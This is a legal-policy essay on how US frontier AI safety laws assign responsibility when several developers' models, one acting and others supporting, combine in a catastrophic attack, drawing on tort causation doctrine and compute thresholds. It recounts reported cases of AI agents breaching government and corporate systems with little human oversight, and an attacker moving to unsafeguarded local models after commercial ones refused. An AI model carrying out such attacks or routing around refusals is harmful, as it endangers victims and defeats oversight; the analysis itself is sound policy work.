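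The acts that make up a crime can also be divided among models. If Model A deceived a bank employee into granting access and Model B then moved the money, neither model may have done enough on its own to commit theft by false pretense. When people divide a crime this way, criminal law holds accomplices responsible for each other's acts. The definition has no such rule for models, although a state could argue that their acts should be judged as if one human had done them all.

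New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". It would be a stretch for a state to treat the two developers as one person on that basis, since companies do not act in concert merely because a customer combines their products without telling them. The phrase would matter more if two companies had trained a model together.

### Two models do the same act

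Parallel conduct is easier to classify. If Models A and B both attacked the same power company without supervision, each did a listed act. The narrow and broad readings would then both cover the two developers, as long as each model contributed materially. Causation may be hard to prove if either attack would have been enough by itself, but that is a separate issue from which model did the act.

When the models attack different targets, the harm threshold can exclude both developers. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 40 and 24 casualties, suppose Model A attacked only the first and Model B only the second. Neither developer's total would exceed 50, even though the same attacker launched both attacks at the same moment. But if the first attack had forced ambulances to divert to the second hospital and worsened the harm there, Model A's developer might have to count the 24 casualties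 as well.

The table shows which developers are within the definition in each situation, based only on casualties, which total 64. Models A and B are both assumed to be frontier models and, except in the last row, to have each contributed materially to all the harm.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks without supervision; B supports it under a person's direction | A's developer | both |
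| B gives expert help with a weapon; A releases the weapon without supervision | both | both |
| A and B each give part of the help with a weapon; neither part is expert-level | neither | neither, unless the help counts jointly |
| A and B attack the same target without supervision | both | both |
| A and B attack separate targets, with 40 and 24 casualties | neither | neither |

### How earlier wordings treated the acting model

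The RAISE Act as first passed would have covered Model B's developer more clearly. It defined critical harm as harm that a large developer caused or materially enabled by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to come about through a weapon or through "an artificial intelligence model engaging in conduct" that met certain conditions. That second model could be any AI model, regardless of who made it or how little computing power its training took. The definition could therefore cover harm that Model B enabled through an act by Model A, or by Model C if it had carried out the attack instead.

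The act also required developers to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether a frontier model could "be combined with other software", or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The current laws do not list this among the subjects a framework must cover.

It also counted conduct that would be "aiding and abetting" a crime if a human did it, so a supporting model could have done a qualifying act. This would not have made Model B the acting model, because the conduct still had to occur without meaningful human intervention.

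The earlier definition would have given Model B's developer a defense that the current one lacks. It excluded harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it by other means. It is unclear whether this exclusion would have covered an attack that a person started but a model carried out.

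When New York amended the law in 2026, it changed "an artificial intelligence model" to "a frontier model". This excludes cases in which only a smaller model does the listed act. The change is weak evidence that legislators also wanted to tie the act to the developer's own model, because the New York State Senate's bill replaced the whole definition with California's wording.

Illinois SB 3444 points more clearly toward a single model. The bill refers to harm caused or materially enabled by a frontier model "through" engaging in unsupervised conduct, and the frontier model is the only thing in the sentence that could be engaging in that conduct. The bill would have protected developers from liability, and the clause granting that protection refers to "critical harms" without specifying whose model caused them. Oddly, Model B's developer could therefore have argued that Model A's act made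 the harm critical and that the bill protected both companies.

### Attacks that used several developers' models

Attackers already combine models from different companies, and one of the best-documented cases resembles the relationship between Models A and B. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the breach, estimated that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026).

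Gambit found that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity across nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The attackers used OpenAI's model to analyze what they had stolen, producing 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and then gave the reports to Claude. The industrial security company Dragos examined the part of the breach that affected a water utility in Monterrey, and its *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the main technical executor and the two companies' models as a "coordinated capability". Claude found a possible route to the utility's industrial control systems, but its attempts to log in failed.

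Some of the facts are in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its usage rules. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of reports made with its model, unless sorting and summarizing documents did not look like a violation. A developer could easily miss a violation when its model plays a supporting role, because the developer may see only the part of the work that looks harmless.

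Amazon described a second campaign that month. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices, a type of network firewall, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which Amazon did not name. One served as the main planner and tool developer, and the attacker used the other for extra help in moving further into a particular network. Because the models mostly planned and wrote code while a person ran the operation, it is doubtful that either did a listed act. If neither did, even the broad reading would not cover either developer.

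Models acted more independently in a campaign that began on September 25, 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The agents ran on Claude and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and their usage cost about $5,000. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a cybersecurity researcher watching the break-ins over a couple of weeks. If both developers' models broke into sites without supervision, this was parallel conduct, and the choice between the narrow and broad readings would not matter.

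Like the invented attack, one reported earlier in September used models from three developers. Forbes Türkiye's *Çinli bir hacker yapay zekayla 100’den fazla şirkete saldırdı* (2026) reports that a hacker used agents from Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and obtained more than 600,000 credit card numbers within days.

The security company CrowdStrike found a mixture of closed and open-weight models in the work of four hacking groups between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says that one group targeted health care organizations in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organizations.

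Outside researchers, rather than the developers, uncovered most of these combinations, often because the attackers were careless. Amazon found attack plans and victims' details on a publicly accessible server, all four groups CrowdStrike described had left their AI infrastructure open, and Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude publicly accessible. A developer's own records usually show only what its own model did. For example, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and its account concerned the misuse of Claude.

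### Human oversight when one model directs another

A cyberattack or serious crime is a listed act only if the model engages in it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The laws do not define this phrase, but the oversight has to be human, so supervision by another model does not count. If Model B had directed Model A throughout the invented attack and no human had followed what either was doing, both models would have acted without meaningful human oversight. Since directing an attack arguably counts as engaging in it, Model B's developer might fall within the definition even on the narrow reading.

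It is less clear whether a person who supervises only the directing model also oversees the acting model. A person who reads and approves each of Model B's plans before Model A receives instructions indirectly oversees Model A's conduct, but a person who gets a summary the next morning does not meaningfully oversee it. A sensible test would be whether the person learned enough about the acting model's conduct in time to change or stop it.

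Merely starting an attack should not count as overseeing it. If it did, a person could choose the targets, start the models and leave, and the attack would fall outside this part of the list. This part would then cover almost nothing except attacks that models begin on their own, and the separate act of evading control might already cover many of those.

A developer could still point out that the list refers to conduct with *no* meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so conduct with any one of the three falls outside it. How much this matters depends on whether a court looks at a long campaign as a whole or in parts. If a person closely supervised the first day of a three-week attack and the models caused the deaths on the last day, it would make more sense to examine the conduct that led to the deaths.

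The recorded attacks vary a great deal in how much human supervision they involved. Live Science's account of the Mexican breach mentions more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,000 executed commands over two and a half months. That averages roughly 13 prompts a day and five commands per prompt, which suggests that people stayed involved. A developer could fairly argue that this was meaningful supervision. In the campaign that began in September, by contrast, Forlini reports that the hacker had nothing more to do after launching the agents. A Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the agents as operating "mostly" on their own.

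*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes another case, in which the attacker deliberately gave up oversight. One operator in Taiwan ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries and instructed them not to bother the operator. The agents also at times produced more data than one person could handle. Even an operator who wanted to supervise them might have had access to all of it but understood too little for meaningful oversight.

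The first RAISE Act and SB 3444 would have made some of these cases simpler, because they referred only to "no meaningful human intervention". An attack would not have been excluded from those definitions because a person watched it without stepping in. Under the current laws, it may be excluded if the watching amounts to meaningful oversight.

The Taiwanese case also shows a limit of the broad reading. Acronis found that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. The operator then used models that ran on local hardware and had no working safeguards. If those models were too small to be frontier models, no frontier model carried out the attacks. The companies behind the commercial models would be outside the definition on either reading, no matter how much harm followed or how much their models had helped. The first RAISE Act would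 not have excluded them for this reason, because it did not require the attacking model to be a frontier model.

### How far the attacks fell below the thresholds

None of these attacks is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone, so each appears to be 51 casualties short of the threshold. How close they came to the $1 billion threshold is harder to measure, because the published accounts do not give total property damage. The table instead shows roughly how high the average damage would have had to be for the total to exceed $1 billion. It treats each campaign as a single incident, which a developer could dispute.

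| Attack | Recorded scale | Average damage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government, from December 2025 | 195 million taxpayer records | $5 per record |
| FortiGate devices, from January 2026 | over 600 devices | $1.7 million per device |
| One group in CrowdStrike's findings, between May and August 2026 | at least 15 organizations | $67 million per organization |
| Card theft reported in September 2026 | over 600,000 card numbers | $1,700 per card number |
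| Website campaign, from September 25, 2026 | about 100 companies | $10 million per company |

Most of these averages seem far too high to be realistic. Amazon saw signs that the FortiGate attacker might have been preparing to use ransomware, but the attacker tended to move on from well-defended networks. The September campaign mainly affected online stores, and EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

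The Mexican breach is the exception, since $5 per record is not obviously too high. But that figure is relevant only if copying a record counts as damage to property or loss of it. The laws cover intangible property, but the agencies still had their records after the attacker copied them, so it is hard to say they lost them. The cost of repairing the systems is a more plausible kind of damage, and Gambit expected recovery to take weeks to months. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said in a company blog post that Live Science quotes that the breach could just as easily have ended with all the data deleted. Deleting 195 million tax records would have been a loss of property in the ordinary sense, and might well have cost the government more than $1 billion.

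## What it means for a model to contribute materially

Even on the broad reading, the definition covers Model B's developer only if the preparatory work contributed materially to the harm. The same condition applies to Model A's developer. Much of the argument after a shared catastrophe would probably be about what "contributed materially" means, because each developer could point to another company's model as the real cause.

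All three laws leave "materially contribute" undefined, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the phrase in its September 2025 analysis without explaining it. Courts usually give undefined words their ordinary meaning, and they often look at how judges have used similar words when the words concern causation.

Most of the earlier cases come from tort law, where causation helps decide who pays damages, whereas under the AI laws it helps decide who must plan for a risk and report an incident. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had been more careful, while the AI laws concern the effects of developing, storing, using or deploying a model at all. If an attacker got around a developer's excellent safeguards, the developer may not have been negligent, but it could still have contributed materially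 to the harm by deploying the model.

The tests from tort law differ mainly when more than one cause would have been enough on its own to produce the harm, so this section uses two versions of the invented attack. In the first, removing any one of the three models would have made the attack fail. In the second, redundant version, Models A and B each attacked the same power company without supervision, at the same moment and by different routes. Either attack alone would have caused the same blackout, with 64 casualties and $1.5 billion of damage. Both attacks depended on Model C's plan.

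### But-for cause

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. To apply the test, a court imagines the same events with one element removed and asks whether the harm would still have happened. In the first version of the attack, all three models are but-for causes.

In the redundant version, Models A and B did the damage, but neither is a but-for cause of the blackout, because either would have caused it without the other. The only but-for cause among the models is Model C, which is too small to be a frontier model. If the laws required but-for cause, neither Model A's developer nor Model B's would have to report an attack that its own model carried out. Tort lawyers have long treated this kind of result as a defect in the but-for test. Their standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it.

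Developers could more often argue that the attacker would have switched to a competitor's model if their own had refused, even though the attacker never used the competitor's model. If courts accepted this argument, each developer's causal responsibility would shrink as more companies built capable models. The developer of the only model able to carry out an attack would clearly be a but-for cause. If five companies had equally capable models, none of them would be, although the public would be in at least as much danger. The argument would weaken the planning duties most, because a developer assessing a model before release could often name a rival model with the same abilities.

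The wording of the laws suggests that a model can contribute materially even if a rival model would have given the same answer. A model that the attacker never used contributed nothing, and its availability does not change what the other model did. The exclusion for publicly accessible information also requires a source other than a foundation model, so the rival model's answer is not enough for a developer to rely on it.

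In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine someone using an AI system to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They assume but-for cause: the person could not have built or used the worm without the system, and could not have done so if the system had had reasonably effective safeguards. In a real case, with several comparable models on the market, a victim might struggle to prove either point. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect the number of companies and users to make causation harder to establish.

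### Substantial factor

American courts have often used a more flexible test, which appears in the Restatement of Torts, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the second edition, from 1965, negligent conduct is a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. The conduct must normally be a but-for cause as well, except when two forces are at work and each would have been enough to cause the harm on its own.

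Under the second Restatement, courts consider how many other factors contributed to the harm, how much effect they had, and how much time passed. They also consider whether the defendant started a force that was still operating when the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted. Model A fits the first description and Model B, in the original attack, fits the second. That makes it harder to hold Model B's developer responsible but does not rule it out, since preparation can be essential to an attack.

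The leading California case is *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1997. A shipyard worker had died of lung cancer after years of exposure to asbestos from many companies' products. The jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2% of the fault, and the court upheld the verdict against the company. A company can therefore be a substantial factor in a death even if it bears a very small share of the responsibility.

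The court described the standard as broad. In a 2020 California appeal excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the judges quote *Rutherford* as requiring only that a contribution be "more than negligible or theoretical". They also list the frequency, regularity and proximity of asbestos exposure as relevant. A court could consider roughly similar factors for an AI model, such as how much of the operation the model handled and how directly that work led to the harm.

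Part of *Rutherford* is specific to asbestos. Scientists usually cannot tell which company's fibers caused a cancer, so the court let victims prove their case by showing that an exposure contributed substantially to the risk of cancer. Justia's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2003), a copy of the standard instruction that California judges give juries, limits this rule to asbestos-related disease. The rule is less necessary after a cyberattack, because computer logs may show what each model did. The low minimum for a substantial factor comes from California's general law of causation, so it is easier to apply to AI than the asbestos rule.

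All three models probably pass this test in both versions of the attack. In the redundant version, Models A and B pass because California courts adopted the test partly to deal with independent causes that would each have been enough to cause the harm.

### Several sufficient causes and trivial contributions

The third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm dates from 2010, drops the phrase "substantial factor" and uses separate rules instead. The basic rule is but-for cause. Section 27 adds an exception for cases where several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Each act then counts as a cause, so models A and B both count in the redundant version.

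The exception also covers acts that could not have caused the harm alone but were enough in combination. The Restatement's example is three people who lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, when any two would have been enough. Each person is a cause, although none is a but-for cause and none could have moved the car alone. The AI equivalent would be three models that each disable one safety system at a chemical plant, where losing any two would have caused the same explosion.

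Section 36 excludes trivial contributions to such a combination. If Models A and B each sent a power company's servers ten million requests a second, and either flood alone would have shut the servers down, another model that added a hundred requests a second would not count. Without this rule, any model with the slightest involvement might be a cause when an attack sends more traffic than it needs.

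This rule does not apply to but-for causes, so a small contribution still counts if the harm would not have happened without it. The AI laws may exclude some of these small contributions, because they require every contribution to be material. Suppose an attack succeeded only because the attacker had used a model to translate a power company's published maintenance schedule. The translation was routine, but a state could argue that anything necessary is material. *Rutherford* gives that argument some support, since the court warned against using "substantial" to excuse a but-for cause that seems small. The developer's better argument would be that the laws cover only a "foreseeable and material risk", and that translating a maintenance schedule does not create one.

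### Material contribution in British law

For 70 years, British courts have used almost the same words as the AI laws. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and there was no known way to prevent that. The rest came from grinding machines whose dust extraction the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the employer liable because the dust from the grinders had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid considered any contribution material unless it was too small for the law to bother with.

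*Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) concerned a hospital patient who choked on her vomit and suffered brain damage. She was weak partly because of negligent care and partly because of pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault. The medical evidence could not show whether she would have escaped injury with proper care. The Court of Appeal held that it was enough for the negligence to have made a more than negligible contribution to her weakness. Investigators might face similar uncertainty about Model B, because they can't rerun the attack without it.

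In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital's delay in treating appendicitis allowed an infection to worsen and damage a patient's heart and lungs. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, held that causes can contribute materially even if they operate one after another. That holding fits the original attack, in which planning and preparation came before execution. But the judges doubted whether *Bailey* had departed from the but-for test.

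None of the three cases involved two causes that would each have been enough alone, so they are less helpful for the redundant version. Taken literally, Lord Reid's description covers both Model A and Model B, but the doubts in *Williams* weigh against counting both. American courts do not have to follow any of these decisions, which are mainly useful as evidence that lawyers ordinarily use "material contribution" to mean any contribution that is more than negligible.

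The table shows which models would count as causes under each test.

| Test | Attack needed all three models | Model A or Model B alone was enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | A, B and C | C only |
| Substantial factor, as in *Rutherford* | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Third Restatement | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| British material contribution | A, B and C | C, and probably A and B |

The main question for a court is therefore whether "materially contribute" requires but-for cause.

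### Similar words in other statutes

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a closely related question in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years for a drug dealer if death or serious injury "results from" the use of the drug. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who took several other drugs and died, and experts could not say that the man would have lived without the heroin. The justices unanimously ruled for Burrage. Because the statute did not define "results from", the Court gave the phrase its ordinary meaning, which it took to require but-for cause.

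In the same opinion, the Court observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. State legislators used the verb "contribute" in the AI laws, so *Burrage* supports a broader reading of them. Developers' lawyers may still cite the case. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS unanimously reverses 8th Circuit's interpretation of causation required by mandatory minimum* (2014) describes the case as an opportunity to argue for restrictive readings of causation requirements in all sorts of statutes. But the Court also relied on the rule that doubts about a criminal statute favor the defendant, and the AI laws carry civil penalties.

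*Burrage* might not help the developers in the redundant version even if the AI laws had used "results from". According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the holding applies "at least" when the drug was not enough by itself to cause the death. The Court therefore did not decide cases in which either of two causes would have been enough by itself.

The AI laws use stricter-sounding words elsewhere. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, critical safety incidents include theft of model weights that "results in" death or injury and loss of control "causing" death or injury. Courts generally assume that different words in the same statute have different meanings, which is another reason not to read "materially contribute" as requiring but-for cause.

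The reporting provisions cover harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which does not seem to require but-for cause. In the redundant version, Model A's developer might argue that the casualties did not result from the risk its own model posed, because Model B would have caused them anyway. But the catastrophic risk is that the developer's conduct will contribute materially to the harm, so once that has happened, the risk has materialized. Requiring but-for cause in the reporting provisions would also make the looser wording in the definition largely pointless.

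A second Supreme Court case from 2014, *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation*, concerned pollution from many sources. The Clean Air Act requires states to prevent emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet an air quality standard. The Environmental Protection Agency first excluded states that contributed less than 1% of the standard at every affected location downwind, then required the others to cut whatever emissions they could below a certain cost. The Court upheld this approach by six votes to two.

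The agency compared the total pollution with the full standard but each state's contribution with only 1% of it, so no state had to exceed the standard alone. The total-harm reading of the AI laws works in much the same way, except that it requires each contribution to be "material" instead of setting a percentage. If the 1% test were applied to the harm thresholds, the cutoff would be half a casualty or $10 million of damage, which Models A and B would easily exceed under any plausible division of the harm.

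Regulators would have trouble copying the screen, however, because the agency had atmospheric models to estimate how much pollution came from each state, and there is no comparable way to estimate an AI model's share of a harm. Measuring each model's activity would be a poor substitute, because one model might find the only way into a network with a single command while another ran thousands that achieved little. If New York's new office issues rules, it would do better to publish examples of material and immaterial contributions than to choose a percentage.

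### How the rule on combined software changed

California's SB 1047 bill came closer to addressing several models directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, describes the risk as a model "causing or enabling" critical harm and does not mention an exclusion for combined software. The version the Legislature passed in August had that exclusion, and most of its provisions referred to "materially enabling" harm. Legislators were probably trying to keep the bill from covering minor contributions. The evidence for this is only moderate, because the June analysis summarized the bill and the final version still had "causing or enabling" in its provision on testing.

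SB 1047's exclusion depended on the model's contribution to the other software's ability to cause or materially enable harm. The current exclusion depends on the model's contribution to the harm itself, and it omits the words "including other models".

SB 53's omission of "including other models" probably changes nothing. The phrase only gave an example of other software, and an AI model is still software without it. A developer might object that a model consists largely of numbers and is not software in the usual sense. If a court agreed, the exclusion would not apply to a combination of two models, but the main definition would still require each developer's conduct to have contributed materially. Inferring much from the omission is also risky, since SB 53 was a new bill and not an amendment of SB 1047.

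The other change matters more. Suppose Model A cut the power to a hospital while Model B disabled the backup generators, and the patients would have survived if either model had failed. Model B contributed to the deaths but did nothing to help Model A cut the power. Model B's developer could have argued under SB 1047 that the exclusion applied because its model had not improved Model A's ability to cause harm, but it cannot make that argument under the current laws.

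The same goes for the redundant version, in which neither model helped the other. SB 1047's exclusion might have applied to both developers, although a state could have argued that two models attacking separately were not "combined". Under the current exclusion, the question is again whether each model contributed materially to the harm. This difference is in the text of the laws, so a court can rely on it without guessing why legislators made the change.

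The wording also affects the reverse case. If Model B improved a hacking tool for Model A, but Model A never used it, Model B contributed to Model A's ability but not to the harm. The current exclusion protects Model B's developer in this case, whereas SB 1047's would not have, though the developer could still have argued that it had not caused or materially enabled the harm.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document that defends the bill, predicts that judges would often consider whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm and whether the attacker could have caused it anyway. A developer might cite this as evidence of how courts should read the phrase in SB 53.

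The prediction would not be strong evidence, because it concerned a different exclusion in SB 1047, for harm that the developer's own conduct had not "caused or materially enabled". Enabling something means making it possible, which is closer to but-for causation than contributing to it is. SB 1047's exclusion for combined software used "materially contribute" and "materially enable" in the same sentence, so its drafters presumably saw a difference between them. Governor Newsom also vetoed the bill, and the summary does not discuss SB 53.

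California's SB 53 used "materially contribute" from at least July 2025. In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly had before it both SB 3444, which used "caused or materially enabled", and SB 315, which used "materially contribute". This suggests that legislators could choose the looser phrase, "materially contribute", deliberately, although Illinois may simply have copied it from California.

### The removed rule on intervening actors

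As the New York State Legislature first passed it, the RAISE Act counted harm inflicted by a person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. Models A and B would easily have met the substantial-factor condition in either version of the attack. Foreseeability is harder to establish, because the attacker's conduct had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from AI companies and experts will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. But a company with millions of users can foresee that someone will misuse its model without thinking a deadly attack is probable. The preventability condition would have helped Model B's developer most. If the attacker's requests looked like ordinary network administration, the developer could say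 that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped them.

The 2026 amendment removed all three conditions. It kept the provision that lets a developer argue that someone else is responsible, but that provision was already in the first RAISE Act alongside the conditions, so it does not replace them. The removal is only weak evidence that New York legislators no longer wanted an attacker's decision to protect the developer, because it came with the New York State Senate's wholesale switch to California's wording, which never had this rule.

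The listed acts are a better guide. The first is expert-level assistance with a weapon, and the recipient will usually be a person who then decides whether to build or release the weapon. If that decision always broke the causal link, the provision would have almost no use. An attacker's deliberate choice therefore cannot by itself prevent the developer's contribution from being material.

Tort law is less settled on this point. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse breaks the causal link only if it was unforeseeable. They also note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because those courts thought such liability would be bad for society or difficult to administer. Those concerns are about making companies pay damages, so they are much weaker reasons to excuse a company from planning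 or reporting.

### How much preparatory work is enough

The best reading is that a model contributes materially if its actions were a more than trivial part of what caused the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. This is the most natural meaning of "contribute", and it avoids clearing both developers when each of their models did enough to cause a disaster by itself.

Tort law can inform this reading, but the reporting standard should stay separate from the test for causation in tort. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If a report under the AI laws amounted to an admission of causation in a damages case, a developer would have a reason to look less closely at what its model had done. The low standard for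 reporting makes more sense if a developer can report without conceding that it legally caused the victims' injuries.

For Model B, the answer depends on what the preparatory work was and whether the attacker used it:

| Model B's work | Material contribution? |
|---|---|
| Found the security flaw through which Model A entered | yes |
| Mapped the network, but Model A ignored the map and found its own route | no |
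| Summarized the power company's public website for background | probably not |
| Wrote working attack code in an hour that would have taken the attacker two days | probably yes |

The last case is likely to be common, because models often save time on work that a skilled person could eventually do. Model B's developer could argue that the attacker would have finished the code without the model and caused the same harm two days later. If the power company would have fixed the flaw in those two days, the argument fails even under the but-for test. If the flaw would have stayed open, Model B is not a but-for cause in the usual sense, but its code still did the damage, and that should be enough for a material contribution.

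## Open-weight, modified and smaller models in the same incident

A model can contribute materially to a catastrophe and still fall outside the laws, because they cover only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the invented attack, Models A and B are above that line and Model C is below it. Many of the leading models of 2026 appear to be below it too, so a real attack could combine three very capable models, none of which counts as a frontier model.

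### How to count training compute

Developers often don't publish the number of operations used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. They usually multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in use at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then multiply by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

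Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the same year, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, but most are probably still below 10^26. A model using 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it, almost 11 times as many as Llama 3.1. A company with enough chips could still publish a model above the threshold at any time.

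A developer can also cross the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model through updates, because the California Legislature included later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations to train an original model and 2 × 10^25 for each of two successive updates, the second update would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. That version would be a frontier model, although no single round of training exceeded the threshold.

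### Leading models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

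Kaplan's disclosure concerns most, but not all, of the models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the frontier-model threshold, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. Nesov had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7.3 × 10^25. Only the earlier estimate would make them frontier models.

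Even an outsider who knew how many chips a company used, and for how long, could misjudge the number of operations by guessing the wrong arithmetic format. Under the law, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. According to Nesov, Nvidia's older chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and its Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast, so the estimate could be off by those factors.

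One model's operation count can decide the outcome for every developer in an incident. The table changes only which models exceed the operation threshold and keeps all other details of the hypothetical attack the same, including the 64 casualties. The narrow reading requires a developer's own model to do the listed act, while the broad reading accepts an act by any company's frontier model.

| Models above 10^26 operations | Covered on the narrow reading | Covered on the broad reading |
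|---|---|---|
| A and B | A's developer | both developers |
| A only | A's developer | A's developer |
| B only | neither | neither |
| none | neither | neither |

When only Model B is above the line, its developer escapes too, because no frontier model carried out the attack.

This strengthens the case of Model B's developer for the narrow reading, because on the broad reading its duties depend on how much computing power a competitor used, which it may have no way to find out. The argument is not decisive, because the reporting deadlines allow for what a developer doesn't know.

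A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer when it releases a smaller one. It keeps its general duties, but its framework and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving other foundation models. If all three models in the attack were below the threshold, the state's frontier AI law would not require anyone to report the attack, even with 64 casualties and $1.5 billion of damage.

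California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models the law leaves out, either because they come from smaller companies or because they are "behind the frontier", might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. They do not seem to have expected that the excluded models would include some that a leading company had used to advance the frontier.

### The person who modifies an open-weight model

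Model C is below the computing-power threshold, and the attacker's changes probably leave it there, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power compared with training it. Only a large modification would raise a difficult legal question. Suppose Model C's developer had used 9 × 10^25 operations and someone else had added 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The added training does not count against Model C's original developer, because that developer did not do it. It is less clear whether the modifier must count the original training along with its own. The definition of a frontier model counts "the original training run" and does not require the same company to have done both. That supports adding the two amounts and treating the modified model as a frontier model.

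But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the modifier has used only 2 × 10^25. Under the two definitions, a frontier model can therefore have no frontier developer. Curl pointed out this ambiguity about fine-tuning. What the person has used seems to be the best guide to who owes duties. Using that test also avoids imposing duties on a small company that makes a minor adjustment to someone else's very large model.

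The modified model's status as a frontier model could still matter to other companies. If the modified Model C carried out the attack without supervision and Model B contributed materially, on the broad reading "a frontier model" would have done a listed act. Model B's developer would therefore be covered, even though neither the person who modified Model C nor its original developer would have any duties.

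The position changes if the open-weight model was above the line when its developer published it. Since deployment includes making a model available for modification, a developer can't reasonably assess the risk of an open-weight release by considering only the published version with its safeguards intact. After an incident, the developer could argue that a heavily retrained copy was no longer its model. That argument would be weak if the attacker only removed a few refusals, because almost all of the model's abilities would still come from the original training.

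Merely hosting a modified copy of a model creates no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes that both regulate only model developers, while SB 1047 also imposed obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

### Derivatives and distilled models in earlier bills

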